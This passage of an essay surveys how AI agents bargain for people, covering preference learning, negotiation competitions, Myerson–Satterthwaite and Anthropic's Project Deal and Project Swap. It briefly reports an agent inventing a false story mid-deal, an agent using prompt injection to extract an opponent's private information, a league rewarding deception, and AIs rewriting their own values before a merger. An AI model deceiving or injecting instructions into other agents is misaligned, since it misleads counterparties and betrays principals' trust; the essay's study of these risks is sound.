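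Suppose a fifth of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. When β is 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, so they choose the answer they prefer more consistently than the majority do, but not ten times as often. The comparisons therefore make all the answers look about equally good, even though the special answer has an average value of 0.2 and the others 0.08.

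Gölz and colleagues used this kind of example to prove that if every user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. The problem gets worse as people choose more reliably, because people who always choose the better answer reveal nothing about how much better it is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the more general point that populations with very different welfare can produce identical comparisons.

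Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, instead fits a single set of scores to everyone's choices, as if they all came from one person. When the trained model is free to give any answer, the usual method's distortion is at least about β for large β. Gölz and colleagues showed only that it grows no faster than β², but Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that it is never more than twice the lower bound. They also found that picking a random person's favourite, which gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, has a distortion that grows with the number of options.

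In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original one, and under this constraint the usual method can do far worse. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives, so the trained model can't give it often either. That leaves a choice between two other answers. Most people like the first a little and the second not at all, but a tiny minority loves the second. If the minority's enthusiasm makes the second answer beat the rare answer slightly more often than the first does, the second gets the higher score, and the trained model gives it almost every time. The loss can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare, it has no limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting.

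These errors matter for Ana if her proxy uses such a model to guess the values she didn't state. The model may capture what most people mildly prefer and miss something that a few people love. A proxy that learns only from Ana can avoid this problem, because under this model many answers from one person do reveal how strong her preferences are. If she wavers when asked about the budget but never about the path, the path probably matters more to her.

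An AI company can't ask every user hundreds of questions, but it can use what it knows about them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) trained a single system that gives different answers to different groups, even when the groups overlap. It achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group, still with only one comparison per user. The distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss, for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This works for coffee because Ana and Ben can drink different ones, which isn't possible when the town must choose one road for everyone.

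## Negotiating with incomplete knowledge of one's own principal

An auction or a vote needs someone to run it and choose the questions. Ana's and Ben's AIs could avoid this need by making each other offers until one accepts. Each AI then works for only one person. If Ana's AI suspects that she would miss something in the archive, it can ask her, and it doesn't need Ben's agreement to wait for her answer.

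But Ana has limited patience, and most questions her AI could ask wouldn't affect the deal, so the AI needs a way to tell which ones are worth asking.

### When to ask

*Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) works out the best order for an agent's questions to its principal in a simple model. For each possible deal, the agent has a probability distribution over its value to the principal and an estimate of the chance that the other side would accept it. Each question tells the agent exactly what one deal is worth to the principal, but carries a penalty for bothering the principal. The agent may propose or accept only deals it has asked about.

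In their example, an agent is buying software for Alice and has almost run out of time. Going without software gives her a utility of 0.2, and each question lowers her utility by 0.2. Within each range below, all values are equally likely.

| Package | Worth to Alice | Chance the seller agrees | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| Premium | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.3 |

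A package's index is the value of a deal in hand at which the gain and loss from asking about the package would be equal. If the agent already had a deal worth 0.37, the risky package would have a 63% chance of being better, by 0.32 on average, so asking about it would gain 0.2. Proposing the premium package brings 0.85 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, an average of 0.525, so asking about that package is worthwhile only if the agent has a deal worth less than 0.325.

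The agent should ask about the package with the highest index, and stop when no remaining index exceeds what it already has. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that this rule is optimal for someone who pays to open boxes and can keep only one prize. Under this rule, the agent first asks about the risky package and accepts it if Alice values it above 0.325. Otherwise it asks about the premium package and proposes that. After costs, this plan yields 0.353 on average, compared with 0.325 from asking only about the premium package and 0.3 from asking only about the safe one.

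The risky package comes first, even though it is no better on average than the safe one, because it might be very good and the agent can drop it if it isn't.

The ban on unknown deals lowers the agent's payoff here. Baarslag and Gerding imposed it because an unknown deal can turn out to be worse than no deal, but the safe package is always worth at least 0.4 and so is never worse than no deal. An agent that accepted the package would get 0.5 on average.

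In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) have the agent act on the average of what a deal might be worth to its user. The agent asks the user a question only if it expects the answer to improve the result of the whole negotiation by enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In their example, Alice's agent can offer a neighbour some of her battery capacity now or some energy in fifteen minutes. The later deal is worth between 0.5 and 1 to her, so the agent plans to propose it first and offer the battery capacity if the neighbour refuses. It could ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75.

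If the immediate deal is worth 0.6, the question is useless, because even after a "no" the later deal would be worth 0.625 on average and the agent would still propose it first. If the immediate deal is worth 0.7, a "no" would lead the agent to propose the immediate deal first. This would gain 0.075, but only if the neighbour would have accepted either deal. If he accepts each with an independent probability of 80%, the question is worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.075 = 0.024.

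Baarslag and Kaisers tested this method in three standard scenarios, including buying a laptop and booking a flight. It did better than choosing the questions that most reduced the agent's overall uncertainty, because much of that uncertainty concerned deals that were unlikely to happen. When there was no penalty for asking questions, it came close to an agent that knew the user's utilities perfectly. Once the penalty for each question reached 6% of the best possible result, it no longer did significantly better than asking nothing. The test conditions favored the agent, because the simulated users always told the truth, the opponent made no offers of its own, and the agent knew how likely the opponent was to accept each deal.

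Like the joint agent that never considered the footpath, Ana's AI won't ask about the archive if it is already sure she cares little about it, and it may sell the letters. A separate AI can at least show her every irreversible deal before signing it, which takes one question per deal.

### The negotiating agents competition

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run every year since 2010. In the early years, each program received its user's complete utility function. In 2019, the organisers gave the programs only a ranking of some of the possible deals, but still scored the results with the hidden utility function. *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* (Aydoğan, Baarslag et al., 2020) lists 21 programs. The winner, AgentGG, averaged 0.757 on a scale where 1 is the best deal for the user. The organisers concluded that a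 partial ranking can be enough to reconstruct the useful part of a utility function.

*Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) describes a program that estimates its principal's preferences from a known ranking of possible deals. It estimates how important each issue is and how good each option is, then adjusts those estimates until the ranking they imply matches the known one as closely as possible. It then searches for deals that are nearly Pareto efficient according to its estimates for both sides. In simulations, it beat winners of earlier negotiation competitions.

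These methods benefit from the strong assumption that a deal's value is the sum of separate values for each issue. One of the competition's scenarios, planning a party, had 3,072 possible deals but only 23 options across its six issues, so an agent can learn a lot from a ranking of 75 deals. It would learn less if the host's preference on one issue depended on another, such as wanting a band only if the room is large enough to dance in.

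An agent can also negotiate with only a ranking of the possible outcomes, without numerical utilities. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (Erlich, Hazon and Kraus, 2018) gives equilibrium strategies for two such agents that take turns making offers, at least when each knows the other's ranking.

In the next competition, ANAC (2020), programs could ask their users for more information. The initial ranking always included the best and worst deals, and a program could ask its user to compare another deal with a list of alternatives. For each question, the organisers subtracted either 0.01 or 0.001 from the utility of the final deal. *AhBuNe Agent* (Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan, 2023) describes the winning program and reports the results of the five finalists.

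| Program | Utility | Cost of questions | Score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 | 52% |
| Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 | 70% |
| Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 | 68% |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 | 54% |
| ANGELparty | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 | 42% |

AhBuNe Agent worked from the ranking without estimating its user's utilities. It started with the best deal and changed a few issues at a time, preferably to options its opponent seemed to want. To find out which issues mattered, it compared the average ranks of deals with different options. If parties in one location ranked far above parties in another, the location was important.

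It never spent more than 0.05 on questions. It asked questions before a negotiation only if its ranking was very short, and by its own formula, none of the four scenarios had a ranking short enough. Otherwise, it waited until the last 2% of the rounds and asked about deals the opponent had already offered, starting with those in which the opponent seemed to have conceded most. This makes sense because, as in the energy example, the other side was likely to accept those deals.

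Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, write that their program, AgentKT, had the highest utility but came fourth because, for a given set of issues, it asked the same number of questions however much it already knew. They add that two finalists asked no questions, which suggests that the initial rankings contained enough information. They don't expect this to be true in general.

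None of these reports on the competition measures how far the deals fell short of the efficient frontier, or how the same programs would have done with full knowledge of their users. Baarslag and Kaisers come closest with their comparison to a perfectly informed agent, but it covers only one side's result.

The 2020 results suggest that ignorance about the user was not the main source of waste. AhBuNe Agent failed to reach a deal in almost half of its negotiations. Its deals were worth 0.86 to its own user and 0.62 to the opponent's. Judging by the averages, its user got only about 0.44 when talks failed. Some failures were probably unavoidable, because walking away was worth about 0.6 in two of the scenarios. But Hamming Agent made deals much more often, and they were more even, worth 0.75 to its own user and 0.69 to the opponent's. The competition rewarded each program only for its own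 user's result, so holding out for a good deal was worthwhile even at the risk of getting none.

The competition has since turned to a different problem. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), every program knew its own utility function, and part of its score depended on how thoroughly it misled its opponent about that function. In the organisers' example, two people share a fruit basket. One likes bananas best. The other likes them least but pretends to love them, "gives them up" as a compromise, and gets all the apples and cherries in return. For 2027, ANAC (2026) plans an additional league in which a program and a human negotiate together against a third party.

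### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Even an AI that knows its principal perfectly can benefit from misleading the other side. Suppose Ben owns the box of letters and Ana wants to buy it. Each AI knows exactly how much money the box is worth to its own principal, but only that the other person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The AIs agree to each name a price at the same time. If Ana's price is at least as high as Ben's, she buys the letters at the midpoint of the two.

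Suppose the letters are worth 60 to Ana and 40 to Ben. If both AIs are honest, she pays 50 and each person gains 10. But Ana's AI can lower the price by naming less, and Ben's can raise it by naming more. In the best-known equilibrium, Ana's AI names two-thirds of her value plus 8.3, and Ben's names two-thirds of his plus 25. Ana's AI therefore names 48.3 and Ben's names 51.7, so there is no sale, although a sale would have made them 20 better off in total. They trade only if the letters are worth at least 25 more to Ana than to Ben.

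The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other procedure can completely solve this problem. Their theorem is about one buyer and one seller of a single item that can't be split. Each knows their own value but not the other's, and the two values are statistically independent. Each value can fall anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Both people care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium with all of the following properties:

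- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.
- Each person, knowing their own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- Nobody else has to put in money.

In the example with values from 0 to 100, no procedure does better on average than the midpoint rule, however many offers, questions or intermediaries it involves. The midpoint rule achieves 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gains. It misses 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain. An outsider could pay both sides to be honest, but this would cost 16.7 on average, as much as the entire gain from trade.

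Asking Ana and Ben more questions wouldn't help, because each AI already knows its own principal's value exactly. Knowing less might even help, because if both AIs sign a binding contract before asking their principals, each principal only has to expect a gain on average over all the values they might turn out to have. A rule that the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published in 1979 then makes honesty an equilibrium and captures the whole gain without outside money.

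The contract has to stay binding even if Ana or Ben comes to regret it. If it splits the average gain equally and Ana then realises that she doesn't want the letters at all, she expects to lose 8.3 by going through with it. Ben expects to lose the same amount if he turns out to value them at 100. Each AI would also need to be sure that the other hadn't secretly consulted its own principal before signing.

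### Showing the other side what one wants

The theorem assumes that nobody can check the other person's value. AIs may be better at checking than humans are. Ana's AI could let Ben's AI inspect its code and its record of her values. Or they could give both records to a program they trust, which reads the two values, sets the price at the midpoint and deletes itself. They would then make every worthwhile trade without needing an outsider's money.

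Forcing disclosure may not even be necessary. If Ana cares little about the letters, her AI gains by proving it, since this lowers the price. Ben's AI can therefore treat a refusal to disclose as a sign that she cares a lot, which gives her AI a reason to disclose unless her value is at the top of the range.

This puts Ana at a disadvantage if she and Ben will deal with each other again. Even if the program reveals only the price of 50, Ben can work out from his own value of 40 that the letters are worth 60 to Ana. He may then ask more for the next box.

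A bigger problem is that the inspection shows what Ana's AI values, which may not be what Ana values. Before the negotiation, she could change her AI to value the letters at 48.3, and Ben could change his to value them at 51.7. Both AIs would then disclose their values truthfully, and there would again be no sale. The theorem applies to this arrangement too, because what Ana herself would pay is still private and choosing an AI's values is another way of naming a figure.

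She might not have to change anything. If she never mentions the letters, her AI will honestly report that the archive is worth only 10 to her. Ben's AI can't tell from the records whether she forgot or kept quiet on purpose. If it was deliberate, she risks her AI refusing a price she would gladly have paid.

Ana has less reason to alter her AI's values if the same AI also does other things for her. An AI that values the letters at 48.3 would later sell them to a collector for 50. As in the assistance games where people receive the rewards from their own demonstrations, misrepresentation is less worthwhile when it has consequences outside the negotiation. Ben could therefore insist on dealing with the AI that manages the rest of Ana's affairs, and on proof that its values haven't changed since before the letters came up. But Ana might have seen the negotiation coming and started misleading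 her AI years earlier.

If a machine could read Ana's values directly from her brain, lying to her AI would be useless. She could still try to care less about the letters before the scan, perhaps by refusing to reread them. If this worked, she would give up less to get the letters but also enjoy them less. She might think this worthwhile beforehand but not afterward.

AIs that merge have the same incentive, even if they have no principals. An AI that expects to bargain over the weights in a merged utility function could first rewrite its own utility function to look harder to satisfy. Checking its source code on the day of the merger wouldn't reveal the change. Rewriting is risky because the merged agent will pursue the altered values, but Ana's altered AI poses the same risk. The merger Dai described therefore avoids the losses from private information only if the AIs can verify both what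 each other's values are now and where they came from.

As in Course Match, large numbers help, and the loss in the theorem shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers of similar items grows. This doesn't help Ana, because only Ben can sell her the letters.

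## Markets in which Claude agents traded for people

The programs in the negotiation competition served simulated users whose preferences the organisers already knew. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two experiments in which AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of real people. Each agent knew little more about the person it represented than what came up in a short conversation, so the experiments test how well agents can trade under fairly natural conditions when they know only some of a person's preferences.

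### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. Everyone had $100 to spend and at the end received a gift card for $100 plus their sales minus their purchases.

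The agents traded in ordinary language in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, they couldn't consult the employees they represented, and nobody had to approve a deal. Anthropic doesn't recommend using agents this way outside an experiment. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

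For research, Anthropic ran three copies of the market alongside the real one. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two copies, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The same people wanted the same things in every run, so Anthropic could compare what each model achieved for them.

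In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed runs, once through each model, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Another estimate, based on the deals in all four runs, is that Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Both amounts are about a fifth of the $12 median price. In the most striking case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

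These price differences are weak evidence about efficiency. The bike went to the same person both times, so the higher price only moved $27 from the buyer to the seller. Missed deals would be a real loss. Haiku users closed fewer deals, but some of those deals may have gone to Opus users instead. The four runs produced 782 deals, an average of 196, and the real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, so there is no sign that weaker agents reduced the total amount of trade.

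After trading ended, the participants saw their results from all four runs without knowing which was real. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. They also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku.

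Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. The fairness ratings support this better than the rankings, which split 17 to 11. With only 28 people, that split is compatible with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. The difference would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, since the bike's owner would see only one of the two prices.

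Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. Adjusting for this reduced the gap to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The agents did follow their instructions. One, for example, bargained throughout in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, as its principal, Rowan, had asked. Apparently, a principal with a weak agent can't compensate by telling it to be tougher.

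### What the interviews left out

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modeled his preferences so accurately. The agent had his taste right but didn't know he already had the snowboard, and a second one is worth much less than the first because a person can only ride one at a time. An interview about what people would like to buy can easily miss what they already own, because they take it for granted. If the agent had shown him the deal before closing it, he could have stopped it.

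Agents can also make things up when they lack information. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them invented a story about moving into a new home. The story did no harm, and the day with the dog went ahead. But an agent might also invent a preference in this way, and its principal would then be bound by it.

Other problems come from what agents reveal. In an all-Opus run, Rowan's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and said it could spend up to $100. The owner's agent first asked for $75, and they settled on $65. Hiding the limit may not be enough, because *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) argues that sellers can infer what a buyer would pay from the way the buyer's agent represents them. Ana's AI has to know how much she loves her family's letters to judge when to stop bidding, but the more that knowledge shapes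 what it writes, the more it may have to pay.

The other side may also try to extract such information. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School had AI agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as jobs and leases. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article in Realtid, one agent tried to make its opponent disclose private information through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message for another AI to obey.

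### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, measured how well the agents understood their principals, which Project Deal had not done. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then bargained with one another over the books. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. According to Realtid, 201 people took part.

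Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent would have given. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61% of pairs of books, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

How useful a given score is depends on which pairs the agent gets right. An agent that knows its principal's favourite and guesses about everything else would score 60%, because it gets all nine pairs that include the favourite right and half of the other 36. An agent with only a faint idea about every pair could score the same. If the favourite is for sale, the first agent knows to try to buy it, while the second will often buy the wrong book.

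Even a perfect interviewer might not reach 100%, because people sometimes contradict themselves, as the laboratory test of Course Match showed. But the language models that answered for simulated students were right more often than these agents. The tasks are too different to compare closely, but a real five-minute chat probably conveys much less than the descriptions those models worked from.

Anthropic found that the market fell short of the best possible outcome mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and that they traded well given what they knew. The principals' own rankings make it possible to separate losses from missing information and losses from poor trading. Suppose the best possible exchange of books would give the principals a total of 100 points by their own rankings. An exchange based on the agents' guesses about those rankings might give them 80,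 or 75 if the agents failed to complete some of the swaps. The principals would then have lost 20 points because the agents lacked information and 5 because they traded poorly.

A split like this can understate the harm done by poor trading. When two agents miss a swap that both wanted, their principals lose only if the agents were right about what their principals like. Agents that misjudge 39% of pairs will sometimes help their principals by missing a swap. With better interviews, more of the missed swaps would have been good ones, and trading skill would matter more.

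Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, the model mattered more than the instructions. Realtid reports that agents told to be ruthless scored only 0.02 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told to see that everybody got a book they liked, while moving from Haiku to Opus gained about six times as much. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, adds that these scores came from Claude's own ranking of the books, and that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

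The gain from a stronger model therefore measures how much better it was at getting what it believed its principal wanted. The principal benefits only to the extent that this belief is correct, so people's enjoyment of their books probably improved less than the scores did.

In Vaccaro's negotiations, by contrast, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. This may not contradict Project Swap, because an agent can be friendly without making concessions.

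A longer chat would presumably raise the 61%, but some of the missing answers may not exist yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often know too little about a subject to have complete preferences, and may be unable to answer a question unless the agent helps them work out what they want. For example, a reader who has never heard of a novel can't say whether they would prefer it to another, but might be able to after reading a page of each. However, an agent that provides the pages also influences the answer, and Ben would have reason to worry if Ana's AI led her to want everything he had.

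### Agents that know exactly what to want

In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), the agents received exact values to pursue, so ignorance of the principal can't explain any of the losses. The experiments tested ten language models and varied how much each agent knew about the other side. Usually the same model played every role.

In one kind of market, two agents exchange two goods, and each holds plenty of what the other prefers. They can send up to eight messages. In another kind, three buyers and three sellers each name a price at the same time and can't revise it. An auctioneer pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

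The agents learned either rankings or exact values. In the exchange, a ranking shows which good the other agent prefers. In the auction, it orders the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. The table gives the percentage of the possible gains that the agents achieved.

| Model and market | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, exchange | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1, exchange | 97.2 | 88.4 |
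| Claude Sonnet 5, exchange | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, exchange | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1, auction | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, auction | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, auction | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.7, auction | 97.4 | 62.1 |

With two goods, some models found nearly all the gains from trade knowing only rankings. Exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna find better trades, but they also let an agent work out how much it can demand before the other side would prefer not to trade. In one pair of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 agents that knew only rankings swapped two units for two, the best possible trade. When they knew exact values, one agent got two units for one, and the total gain fell by a quarter.

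Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers that raised an agent's own gain while lowering both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to make them, the average number of these counteroffers for GPT-6 Sol rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation when the agents knew exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

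Rankings became less adequate as the number of goods grew. With ten goods, disclosing exact values instead of rankings improved the results of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Conversation can partly replace this disclosure. When GPT-5.1 agents initially knew nothing about each other's values, allowing twelve messages instead of two raised their results by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when they knew each other's values fully.

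Under the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, missed sales result from private information, so it is surprising that the agents in the auctions missed more sales when nothing was private. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and a buyer's value is 60, and both know it. Any price in between would benefit both, but if the seller asks for 55 and the buyer bids 45, there is no sale and they can't try again. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 named prices that matched buyers and sellers well enough to capture over 99% of the possible gains, but they lost more than a third of those gains by demanding too much.

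Disclosing values can also make deals more likely but less even. In bargaining over a single item with four messages, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only whether a mutually beneficial price existed, and 93% of the time when they knew each other's exact values. But the average balance score, which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side takes everything, fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A 70–30 split would score 0.84, and a 94–6 split about 0.24.

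Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that aimed to maximise the total gain but left both agents free to refuse its proposals. Given exact values, the mediator produced nearly optimal results in markets where agents who negotiated directly did better with rankings than with exact values. As in a merger, one program has both sides' values and looks for the largest total, but the mediator doesn't hold anyone's resources, and Ana could still refuse its proposals.

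### Finding someone to trade with

In a larger market, agents also have to find the right partner. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants. Each customer's agent knew which dishes and amenities the customer required and had to find the cheapest business that offered all of them. A meal that lacked even one was worth nothing to the customer.

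When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, where the agents wrote their own queries and sorted through the results, every model did worse. Customers' gains also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

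Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see, and all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this bias made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one, which would give businesses a reason to spend money on responding faster. These failures happened even though each customer's wishes fitted into a sentence or two. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may search better.

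### From books to lasting agreements

In both of Anthropic's markets, the agents could sell only what their principals had listed. This protected even values that the principals never stated. Someone who loved their grandmother's ring could keep it by leaving it off the list, without telling Claude that it mattered. But the limit doesn't protect something a principal values if it is part of a listed item. Ana's letters would be safe if she had listed only a desk and a lamp, but if she had listed the archive as one item, her agent could have sold them with it.

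The possible losses were also small and mostly reversible. Someone with two snowboards could sell one, and someone who disliked a book could pass it on. The participants were volunteers who worked together and would see each other again, so they had good reason to hand over what their agents had promised. Anthropic acknowledges that the market wasn't especially competitive, and that companies might learn to design offers that attract AI agents' attention in ways that don't benefit people.

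An agreement over the building site could bind Ana and Ben for decades. Their AIs would have to interpret it in situations nobody foresaw, renegotiate parts of it, and notice if the other side stopped complying. A week of selling bikes doesn't test whether AIs can do these things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but still have trouble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

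If the agents' main problem in Project Swap was that they knew too little about their principals, merging would have helped little. A single Claude in charge of all the books, working from the same five-minute chats, would have made the same mistakes about who likes what. It could have avoided only the smaller losses from trading. For principals like Ana and Ben, better interviews would help more than a merger.

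This is less reassuring against the competitors Dai had in mind. An AI that wants only paperclips already knows what it wants, so it loses nothing from a bad interview, whether it merges or trades. People would spend far more than five minutes preparing an agent to negotiate something important, so their disadvantage should be smaller than it was for the books. But the extra preparation takes time, and Ana can't try out thirty years of an agreement the way a reader can try a chapter before choosing a book.

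Anthropic has since consulted law firms about how an agent should represent a person, Realtid reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with the person it represents during a negotiation, and has explored having people sign a document confirming the agent's assignment and rules. The Project Swap researchers also suggested that agents might need a licence, as brokers do, and a test of whether they understand their client.

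## Changing the agents' instructions so that no principal is worse off

When two agents in Anthropic's markets couldn't agree on a price, the seller kept the bike and nobody was hurt. Failing to agree is much worse when each side can harm the other. If Ana's and Ben's AIs both insist on the whole budget, the result might be a lawsuit that blocks the site for years. Ana and Ben may have no idea how likely this is, because they left the bargaining to AIs that understand it better than they do.

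*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows that principals can sometimes make such conflicts less harmful without predicting what their agents will do. Before the agents start, the principals jointly change their agents' instructions. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

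### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country has an expert agent decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first. Aliceland's agent chooses the row and Bobbesia's agent chooses the column.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
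|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country with an army can invade one without, so raising an army is better whatever the other side does. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, and it is hard to say which will happen. Each agent wants to demand the desert if the other will refrain, and to refrain if the other will demand it. If both demand it, there is a devastating war.

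The countries can prevent the war by giving both agents new instructions. Neither agent may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of demands without armies as worth −3 to their country, although it is really worth 1. To the agents, the new game has the same payoffs as the four corner outcomes of the old one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how agents play. First, agents never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing the worse option doesn't change how they play. Second, once all such options are removed, agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Given these assumptions, each outcome under the old instructions corresponds to one under the new.

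| Who demands the desert | Worth under the old instructions | Worth under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the war outcome changes in value, and both countries prefer what replaces it, so they don't need to know how likely the war was. If each agent would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. If there was never going to be a war, the change makes no difference. A country whose agent would have won the desert still wins it, which an agreement to share the desert wouldn't guarantee.

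The instructions have to be conditional, since a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion. Each country tells its agent to follow the new rules if the other country's instructions match, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that neither country can then gain by changing only its own instructions, provided that each would do at least as well in the original game as it could against an opponent trying to hurt it. In this game, a country facing such an opponent can still get 0 by keeping an army but not demanding the desert, while the other country demands it.

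*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning more widely, including to people who design rules for others. For example, an arbitrator might be able to tell that one procedure is better than another for both Ana and Ben without predicting how their AIs will behave under either.

### What the principals have to compare

Aliceland only has to say whether it prefers a clash without armies to a war, and whether each of the other three outcomes is at least as good without armies as with them. Ordinal information is enough because these comparisons are between definite outcomes. Even the −3 is unnecessary, because Aliceland can tell its agent to treat a clash without armies exactly as it would have treated a war. Nobody needs a complete utility function, a common scale, weights or an estimate of how likely war is. The agents still have to decide how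 hard to bargain, and an agent that knows its principal well will do this better.

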